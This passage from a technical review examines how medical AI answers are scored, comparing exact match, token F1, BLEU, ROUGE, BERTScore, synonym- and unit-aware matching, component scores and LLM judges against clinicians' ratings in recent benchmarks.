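Two 2026 studies suggest the damage depends on the type of answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Schema-Constrained Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) describes a system that fills in forms from clinical transcripts. Over 199 cases, it produced 2,236 correct values and 608 wrong or extra ones, and it missed 485. Most errors were items the system added or left out, and differences in wording caused fewer. But the system exactly matched none of the 12 descriptions of pain in the references. Temperature units also failed systematically because the form and the references encoded them differently.

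In *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026), five models listed the medications of 200 patients. A drug counts as correct only if its string is identical to the reference, so "metformin 500mg" fails against "Metformin 500 MG Oral Tablet". The paper therefore treats its scores as a lower bound. Token F1 would give this pair only 0.29, because "500mg" without a space is a different token from "500".

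### Matching concepts instead of strings

A short medical answer has to get every detail that affects a decision right, but it doesn't have to match the reference answer word for word. "Collapsed lung" and "pneumothorax" can name the same condition, so a scorer that rejects one of them can mark a correct answer wrong because of its wording.

The simplest fix is again a list of accepted answers. In *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, Mehmood, Khan and colleagues (2026) recommend this for questions about medical images and would use token F1 only for partial credit on answers with several parts. Even for those answers, counting whole items, as *ListQA* does, is safer. Token F1 gives "aspirin and warfarin" 0.67 against "aspirin and clopidogrel", partly because "and" matches, although only one of the two drugs is right.

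Someone has to check the lists of accepted synonyms, because a phrase may be acceptable for one question and wrong for another. "Collapsed lung", for example, can mean pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the chest, or atelectasis, in which part of the lung deflates without such a leak, and doctors treat the two differently. *PaperSearchQA* (2026) uses a language model to generate synonyms for 1,609 questions from BioASQ, an annual competition in biomedical question answering, to make exact match usable. This takes little effort, but if a synonym on the list is wrong, every system that answers with it is marked correct.

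Loosening the string comparison is a worse fix. "Hypothyroidism" and "hyperthyroidism" are opposite disorders, but they differ by only two single-character edits, so the edit-distance rule in *EffGen* would accept one for the other.

A more general method gives each answer a code from a medical classification and compares the codes. Mitchell and colleagues' system used two further models to turn its answers into codes from ICD-O-3, the international classification of tumours. It chose the correct code for the tumour's site in 71.58% of cases and for its type in 83.87%. For broader groups of codes, the figures were 93.53% and 97.6%.

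The 22-point difference for sites shows how much the level of detail matters. The group code C34 covers the whole lung, so an answer with the wrong lobe counts as correct. That is fine for counting lung cancers but not for planning an operation. An evaluator has to choose the level of detail that the question requires, much as Lau and colleagues did by hand.

Coding also introduces errors. Šuster and Daelemans decided against using codes as the answers in *CliCR* because the software sometimes links only part of a phrase to a concept. Codes for conditions generally leave out negation and the side of the body affected. "No pneumothorax" and "left pneumothorax" both contain the concept pneumothorax, so a scorer has to compare these details separately.

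Doing that automatically is hard. In *ClinicalBench*, 28 of the 78 faulty questions, the largest group, came from software that misclassified whether and when a condition applied to the patient. It interpreted "history of heart failure" to mean the heart failure was over, but doctors use the phrase for a chronic condition.

Some recent metrics compute F1 over medical concepts. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), for example, extracts medications, symptoms, dosages and other medical terms from the model's answer and the reference answer, then compares them. "Oral medication" does not match "metformin" because it is too general. The language models in the study averaged only 6.2% on this measure, which the paper attributes to vague answers. If the matching also misses synonyms, some of the low score comes from rejecting correct answers.

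BioASQ has moved in the same direction. Its 2026 task on extracting facts about gut bacteria and the brain has new subtasks that require systems to link each term to a concept in a standard vocabulary (Nentidis, Katsimpras et al., 2026, *Overview of BioASQ 2026*). One subtask scores the relations between the linked concepts, regardless of the words in the text.

### What BioASQ's "strict accuracy" measures

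Factoid questions in BioASQ's question-answering task ask for a single name, such as a disease or a gene. Under BioASQ's *Evaluation Framework Specifications*, a system returns up to five names for each question. The "strict" in strict accuracy refers to ranking, so a question counts as correct only if the first name is right, while lenient accuracy accepts a right name anywhere in the list.

Strict and lenient accuracy can rank systems differently. In the first batch of results in BioASQ's *Task 11b*, from 2023, one system scored 0.368 on strict and 0.579 on lenient accuracy, while another scored 0.421 on both. These scores fit a batch of 19 questions, in which the first system would have ranked the right name first for seven questions and lower for four, while the second would have ranked it first for eight and lower for none. The second system is better for a doctor who reads only the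 top answer.

Strict accuracy addresses one medical concern, that the first answer someone sees should be right, but it recognises a synonym only if the list of accepted names includes it.

### Matching numbers with their units

Doses and test values need a different comparison, which works on parts of the answer:

1. Extract each number and its unit from the original text, before any clean-up deletes decimal points.
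2. Convert the units, so that "0.5 g", "500 mg" and "500mg" become equal.
3. Translate expressions of timing, so that "bid" and "twice daily" become equal.
4. Compare the drug as a concept, and the dose and the timing as numbers.

Requiring the drug, dose, unit and frequency each to match accepts "25 mg of metoprolol two times a day" for "metoprolol 25 mg twice daily" and rejects the same answer with 50 mg. Comparing the total per day would accept "50 mg once daily", which is a different prescription. DROP's rule, which sets F1 to 0 when the numbers differ, doesn't require the units to match, so it would still give "levothyroxine 50 mg" 0.67 against "levothyroxine 50 mcg".

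*FDARxBench* (2026), a benchmark on drug labels, has a similar rule in its grading instructions. If the reference gives a specific dose, frequency or threshold, the answer must contain the same key numbers, though the order may vary ("once daily 5 mg" is as good as "5 mg once daily"). An answer can also be wrong for omitting a major restriction, such as the level of kidney function at which a rule applies. "Take as directed on the label" usually counts as no attempt, which separates evasive answers from dangerous ones.

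Numbers do not always have to match exactly, however. Low-dose aspirin is usually 75 mg in Britain and 81 mg in the United States, so a grader might reasonably accept either answer to a general question about low-dose aspirin. *FDARxBench* instructs graders to reject numbers that differ in a way that would change dosing or eligibility. An evaluator can write such tolerances into the accepted answers, but a clinician should set them for each question.

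Multiple choice can test exactness without marking a correct answer wrong for its wording, provided that the wrong options are close to the right one. In *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), a benchmark on hospital discharge summaries, each question has four wrong options. The instructions call for at least one that differs from the correct answer in exactly one clinical detail, if possible a number from elsewhere in the same patient's notes. Choosing that option scores 0. As with the multiple-choice version of *AusClinBench*, though, the format may make the questions easier.

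Planting errors is an easy way to test any scorer. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) prompts a language model to change exactly one dose or time interval in a health answer to a value that could plausibly harm someone who followed it. The same procedure works for short answers. For each reference, the evaluator makes one harmful change and one harmless rewording, then counts how many harmful versions the scorer accepts and how many rewordings it rejects. Exact match will reject nearly all of both, and token F1 will often score the harmful version higher, as it did with metoprolol. A scorer that compares concepts, numbers and units should accept the rewordings and reject the harmful versions, and its failures show which synonyms or units to add.

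## Long medical answers: what overlap metrics miss

Exact match scores almost every paragraph-length answer 0, because two doctors who agree completely will still word their advice differently. For this reason *MedGEN-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of medical image tasks, uses exact match only for multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions. BLEU, METEOR and token F1 give paragraphs graded scores, but they measure shared vocabulary, so an error or omission lowers the score only as far as it changes the words.

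Soni and Demner-Fushman (2026), in *Automated evaluation can distinguish the good and bad AI responses*, collected AI answers to patients' questions about hospital stays. In one case, a relative asks whether an 88-year-old woman needed the antibiotics she received after a head injury. The clinician's reference answer explains that she had developed pneumonia and needed the antibiotics. The table shows token F1 scores, calculated after SQuAD clean-up, for three systems' answers and one invented answer.

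| Answer | Quality | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray showed pneumonia, antibiotics started at once, she improved | rated best on every criterion | 0.41 |
| No information on whether the antibiotics were needed | rated worst at answering the question | 0.25 |
| Antibiotics were a precaution after the head injury | rated worst on facts | 0.17 |
| The reference with "necessary" changed to "unnecessary" | wrong conclusion (invented) | 0.98 |

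F1 correctly ranks the best of the three real answers above the other two. But the invented answer, which tells the family the opposite of the truth, gets more than twice the F1 of that best answer. It also gets 0.95 on BLEU-4 and 0.98 on METEOR. F1 penalizes omissions only slightly. An answer that copies a 100-token reference but drops a ten-token warning still has an F1 of 0.95.

### Expert ratings of open medical answers

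The *MORQA* benchmark (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) tests how closely automatic metrics follow expert ratings in English and Chinese, using three datasets for each language. Two of them, DermaVQA and WoundcareVQA, have versions in both languages and pair patients' questions with photos of skin problems and wounds. The third English dataset, LiveQA, contains questions that people sent to the US National Institutes of Health, and the third Chinese dataset, MedDialog, contains online consultations.

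Medical professionals wrote the reference answers. According to the paper, each question has two to four or more references. This is true of the photo datasets, but LiveQA has 62 references for 40 questions and MedDialog has one per question. The benchmark includes 16,041 expert ratings. The table shows each metric's correlation with the ratings of single answers, as the average of Kendall's τ, Pearson's r and Spearman's ρ.

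| Metric | DermaVQA (English) | LiveQA (English) | WoundcareVQA (English) | DermaVQA (Chinese) | MedDialog (Chinese) | WoundcareVQA (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU (deltaBLEU variant) | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| BERTScore | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
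| LLM judge, GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| LLM judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Yim and colleagues did not test METEOR or token F1. The closest metric to F1 that they tested is ROUGE-1, which also counts single words, and it barely correlates with the English ratings. The LLM judges do better, though their correlation of about 0.4 is still modest.

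On two of the Chinese datasets, BERTScore does at least as well as the judges. Yim and colleagues think this is because those answers are shorter. The rating task probably matters too. The Chinese rater scored answers for consistency with the references, which is close to what these metrics compute, while the doctors who rated the English photo datasets could depart from the references.

#### Experts scored against experts

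Yim and colleagues also scored one expert's answer to each wound question against the other two experts' answers, and GPT-4o's answers against all three experts' answers.

| English wound answers | Expert's answer | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.047 | 0.062 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.435 | 0.450 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.552 | 0.615 |
| Acceptable to human experts | 0.975 | 0.863 |

GPT-4o scored higher than the doctors on all three automatic metrics, but human experts rated it lower. Part of this disagreement comes from the set-up, because a third reference tends to raise BLEU. The ROUGE-L gap is much wider in Chinese, at 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.23 for the doctors, although human experts accepted only 66% of GPT-4o's Chinese answers.

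The BLEU of 0.047 is also a useful reference point for open medical questions, where a system that scores 0.05 may be answering as well as a doctor or answering badly.

### Ranking systems on questions about hospital stays

Soni and Demner-Fushman got more encouraging results. They had 28 systems answer 100 questions in at most 75 words each, using an excerpt from the patient's notes. Three medical students rated each of the 2,800 answers on whether it answered the question, used the notes correctly and drew on sound medical knowledge. The researchers then ranked the systems by these ratings and by each automatic metric, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ.

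They scored the answers against two reference texts. One was a clinician's answer, and the other was the question joined to the sentences in the notes that experts had marked as essential. The ranges in the table cover two ways of combining the students' ratings.

| Metric | Reference text | τ, answers the question | τ, uses the notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | clinician's answer | 0.52 to 0.56 | – |
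| ROUGE-1 | clinician's answer | 0.41 to 0.44 | – |
| BLEU | notes | −0.39 to −0.38 | 0.31 to 0.44 |
| SARI | notes | −0.43 to −0.40 | 0.55 to 0.66 |

Leaving ties aside, a τ of 0.56 means that BERTScore orders about 78% of system pairs the same way the students do. ROUGE-1 matches the students' order on about 72% of pairs. BLEU scored against the notes matches it on only about 30%, which is below the 50% expected by chance.

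The figures are negative because a system that copies from the notes overlaps heavily with them, and the students gave low marks to answers that restated the notes without answering the question. Since copying raises overlap, overlap with the notes is a fair sign that a system has used them. A BLEU score for a medical answer therefore means little unless the paper identifies the reference text.

Even BERTScore puts about one pair in five in the wrong order, so it is generous to describe the automatic rankings as having "closely matched" the human ones, as the abstract does. The students also often disagreed with each other, with all three choosing the same label for only 40% of answers when judging whether the answer addressed the question.

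### Why the two studies differ

For ROUGE-1, τ is at least 0.41 in the hospital study but between 0.04 and 0.13 in MORQA's English datasets. Most of the difference is probably because the hospital study ranked systems by their average scores over 100 cases, so errors on single answers could cancel out, while MORQA ranked single answers.

The questions differ too. A good answer drawn from one note in at most 75 words has fairly fixed content, such as the pneumonia, the X-ray and the antibiotics. Someone who sends a doctor a photo of a rash can get several good replies with little in common. The 28 systems also ranged from poor to good, which made them easier to rank.

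How well overlap measures quality depends on what the reference contains. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) compared models' summaries of hospital stays with the ones physicians wrote. Most of the facts in the physicians' summaries had no identifiable support in the records the models received. For a general-purpose model, ROUGE-L correlated at 0.49 with how well a summary reproduced these unsupported facts and at 0.10 with how well it reproduced the supported ones. For BLEU-4, the correlations were 0.43 and 0.04. A model could raise its score by guessing what a physician would have written.

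Overlap metrics detect some omissions. In *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD* (2026), radiologists counted the errors in reports on cone-beam CT scans. BLEU and ROUGE-L correlated at −0.45 to −0.48 with the number of omissions, and at −0.32 to −0.36 with the number of incorrect statements. A missing finding removes a whole phrase from the report, while a wrong side or grade may change only one word.

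### F1 with medical synonyms

If wording is the problem, the obvious repair is to teach the metric medical synonyms. Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, tried this on HIVMedQA, their set of 63 open questions about HIV care. Their metric, MedSynF1, works as follows:

1. A language-processing tool picks out the medical terms in the reference and the candidate.
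2. Each term gets a set of synonyms from a dictionary that GPT-4o generated from the reference answers.
3. A second tool reduces words to their dictionary form, so that "diagnosed" and "diagnosing" match.
4. Two terms match if their synonym sets have at least one entry in common.
5. The matches go into the usual formula for F1.

Suppose the reference contains the terms "hypertension" and "metformin", and the candidate contains "high blood pressure", "metformin" and "diet". If synonyms don't count as matches, only "metformin" matches, and F1 is 2 × 1 / (3 + 2), or 0.40. Counting synonyms also matches "high blood pressure" to "hypertension", which raises F1 to 0.80.

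To find out how high a correct answer can score, the researchers had GPT-4o rephrase the reference answers and scored the results. Plain F1 averaged only 0.47. Adding synonyms from SNOMED CT raised it to 0.49, and adding synonyms from either WordNet or GPT-4o raised it to 0.50. The best result, 0.53, came from adding dictionary forms to GPT-4o's synonyms. So a correct answer that is worded differently still loses almost half its score, and synonyms account for little of the loss.

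The matching rule can also give false credit. If the dictionary lists "collapsed lung" under both "pneumothorax" and "atelectasis", the two terms match.

Real answers scored far lower than the rephrased references, mainly because they were longer. For one question, the reference diagnosis was progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, a brain infection. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct diagnosis and explained it, but scored 0.20. The table compares MedSynF1 with the knowledge scores, from 0 to 5, that GPT-4o gave the same models when used as a judge.

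| Model | LLM judge, knowledge | MedSynF1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.49 | 0.22 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.43 | 0.17 |
| Meditron 3 70B (medical) | 3.90 | 0.23 |
| Med42 v2 70B (medical) | 3.90 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.66 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.13 | 0.15 |

MedSynF1 gives the tiny Llama 3.2 1B about the same score as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But one of Llama's answers included the dangerous advice that patients should take their HIV drugs less often as the amount of virus in their blood rises. The judge gave that answer an average of 1.8 out of 5.

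Four clinicians rated nine of the answers. MedSynF1 had a Spearman correlation of 0.235 with their knowledge ratings, while the judge's correlations with their ratings ranged from 0.60 to 0.82, depending on the criterion. Nine answers are too few to say much about MedSynF1, but its ranking of the models is hard to defend anyway. The judge also rated the safety of the answers 1.22 points higher than the clinicians did, which is worrying.

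### Component scores

A single number can hide a dangerous answer, so some researchers score several qualities separately and then combine them. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* combines four:

| Component | Weight |
|---|---|
| F1 over medical terms | 0.30 |
| Similarity of meaning, from sentence embeddings | 0.30 |
| Factual consistency, from a model that detects contradictions | 0.25 |
| Overlap between lists, such as lists of symptoms | 0.15 |

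The separate components are more useful than the total. An answer that contradicts the reference can get 0 for consistency and still reach a total of 0.75, so consistency works better as a safety check that every answer has to pass than as a quarter of the total. A correct answer that uses synonyms and has no list can get 0 on two components, which limits its total to 0.55.

The F1 over medical terms can also be unreliable. In a check on 20 samples, the software found 78 of the 127 key terms that people had marked, or 61%. It deliberately ignores synonyms, so "myocardial infarction" does not match "heart attack". GPT-4's description of high blood pressure was correct but general, and it scored 0.73 on similarity and 0.03 on medical terms.

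In one test, the models received the reference text along with the question, yet their average F1 over medical terms stayed below 10%. The metric is probably missing many of the matches, since a model given the reference is unlikely to leave out nearly all its terms. The paper instead attributes the low scores to the models' architecture.

Extracting every medical term correctly would still not be enough to evaluate an answer. *MedGEN-Bench* rejects keyword matching of clinical facts because keywords cannot reliably capture whether a finding is present or absent, where it is, on which side, or how severe it is.

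### Copying guideline text instead of rewriting it

Changing the task can make the answers easier to check. In *SafeLLM*, Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026) had language models answer doctors' questions by selecting passages from hospital guidelines. In their LINES method, the model sees the guideline with numbered lines and returns only line numbers. A program then prints those lines, so the answer cannot contain an invented dose. In a second method, Safety, they asked the model to copy the smallest set of sentences that answers the question and covers any safety-critical information.

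Three clinicians reviewed answers from one model, gpt-oss-120b, to 96 questions about acute care. They compared the answers with the guidelines and did not see the reference answers.

| Measure | LINES | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 109 | 45 |
| Word precision | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Word recall | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Word F1 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Medical-term F1 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Clinicians: "just right" | 62.5% | 51.0% |
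| Clinicians: major omission | 0% | 16.7% |
| Clinicians: major addition | 6.2% | 1.0% |

Both kinds of F1 rank Safety first, although it left out something important in one answer out of six. F1 treats unnecessary and missing lines as equally bad, but the clinicians did not. Recall ranks the methods correctly, and so would METEOR's nine-to-one weighting of recall over precision. Applied to the average precision and recall, that weighting gives about 0.88 for LINES and 0.79 for Safety, before any penalty for word order.

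For long medical answers, precision and recall are worth reporting separately, because a system can easily inflate recall by returning more text. On long national guidelines, LINES with GPT-5 mini returned an average of 441 words per question, while the references averaged 28.

The type of reference also matters. The references for the 96 questions were lines from the guidelines, which favors a system that copies. On a second set, where clinicians wrote the references in their own words, LINES's word recall fell from 0.94 to 0.57. The guidelines for the second set were also about four times as long, so the wording explains only part of the drop.

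A system that copies its answers can't invent text, but it can still copy the wrong text. Clinicians found four of the 96 LINES answers irrelevant to the question. The three reviewers were also study authors. The method does not handle flowcharts or tables, where guidelines often list doses.

### Human review and its limits

*Overview of the ClinIQLink 2025 Shared Task on Medical Question-Answering* (Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman, 2025) describes a competition with 4,978 questions that used human review alongside automatic scores. The organisers scored free-text answers with BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and their own embedding-based score, which adds up the similarity of words, sentences and whole answers. Strong models often scored above 0.60 on the embedding score but below 0.05 on the overlap metrics because they paraphrased.

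The embedding score did not separate good models from weak ones very well either. Llama 3.3 70B answered 80% of multiple-choice questions correctly and Llama 3.2 1B answered 38%, but their embedding scores on short free-text answers were 0.235 and 0.181. Colelough and colleagues concluded that their automatic metrics were "not effective" for open answers and could not distinguish the top responses from mediocre ones.

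They therefore asked people to rank eight shuffled answers to each question, seven from AI systems and one the reference, and to label each as good, okay or bad. The annotators were paid medical students, according to the paper, although its abstract refers to a physician panel. The paper does not report their rankings, so no human ratings support its later claim that embedding similarity follows clinical accuracy much more closely than overlap does.

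Human review is slow, which is why many researchers turn to LLM judges. Medical answers expose several of their weaknesses:

- They need the reference. In Yim and colleagues' tests on skin questions, removing it cut GPT-4o's correlation with the doctors from 0.38 to 0.18. On HIVMedQA, removing it raised the judge's scores by an average of 0.73 points out of 5.
- They are worse at noticing what is missing. On the English skin questions, the three strongest judges had correlations of 0.32 to 0.39 with the doctors' ratings of factual accuracy, but only 0.17 to 0.23 with their ratings of completeness.
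- They can share a blind spot with the model they grade. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, warns that a GPT-based judge may pass errors that GPT models systematically fail to recognise. It also reports that judges are poor at finding invented facts in clinical summaries.

Adding more LLM judges does not solve this, because they can agree with each other and all be too lenient. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four LLM judges with clinicians on 50 answers, and all four were more lenient than the stricter clinician. Requiring a unanimous verdict seemed to work better than a majority vote, but the sample is too small to be sure.

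High agreement with physicians can also be misleading. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, tested five judges on 6,853 criteria that physicians had already marked as met or not met. The physicians had marked 77% as met, so a judge that passed everything would agree with them 77% of the time. Some judges did pass nearly everything, while GPT-5 was too strict, passing nearly 19 percentage points fewer criteria than the physicians did. The paper therefore separately counted how many of the criteria marked as not met by physicians each judge also failed.
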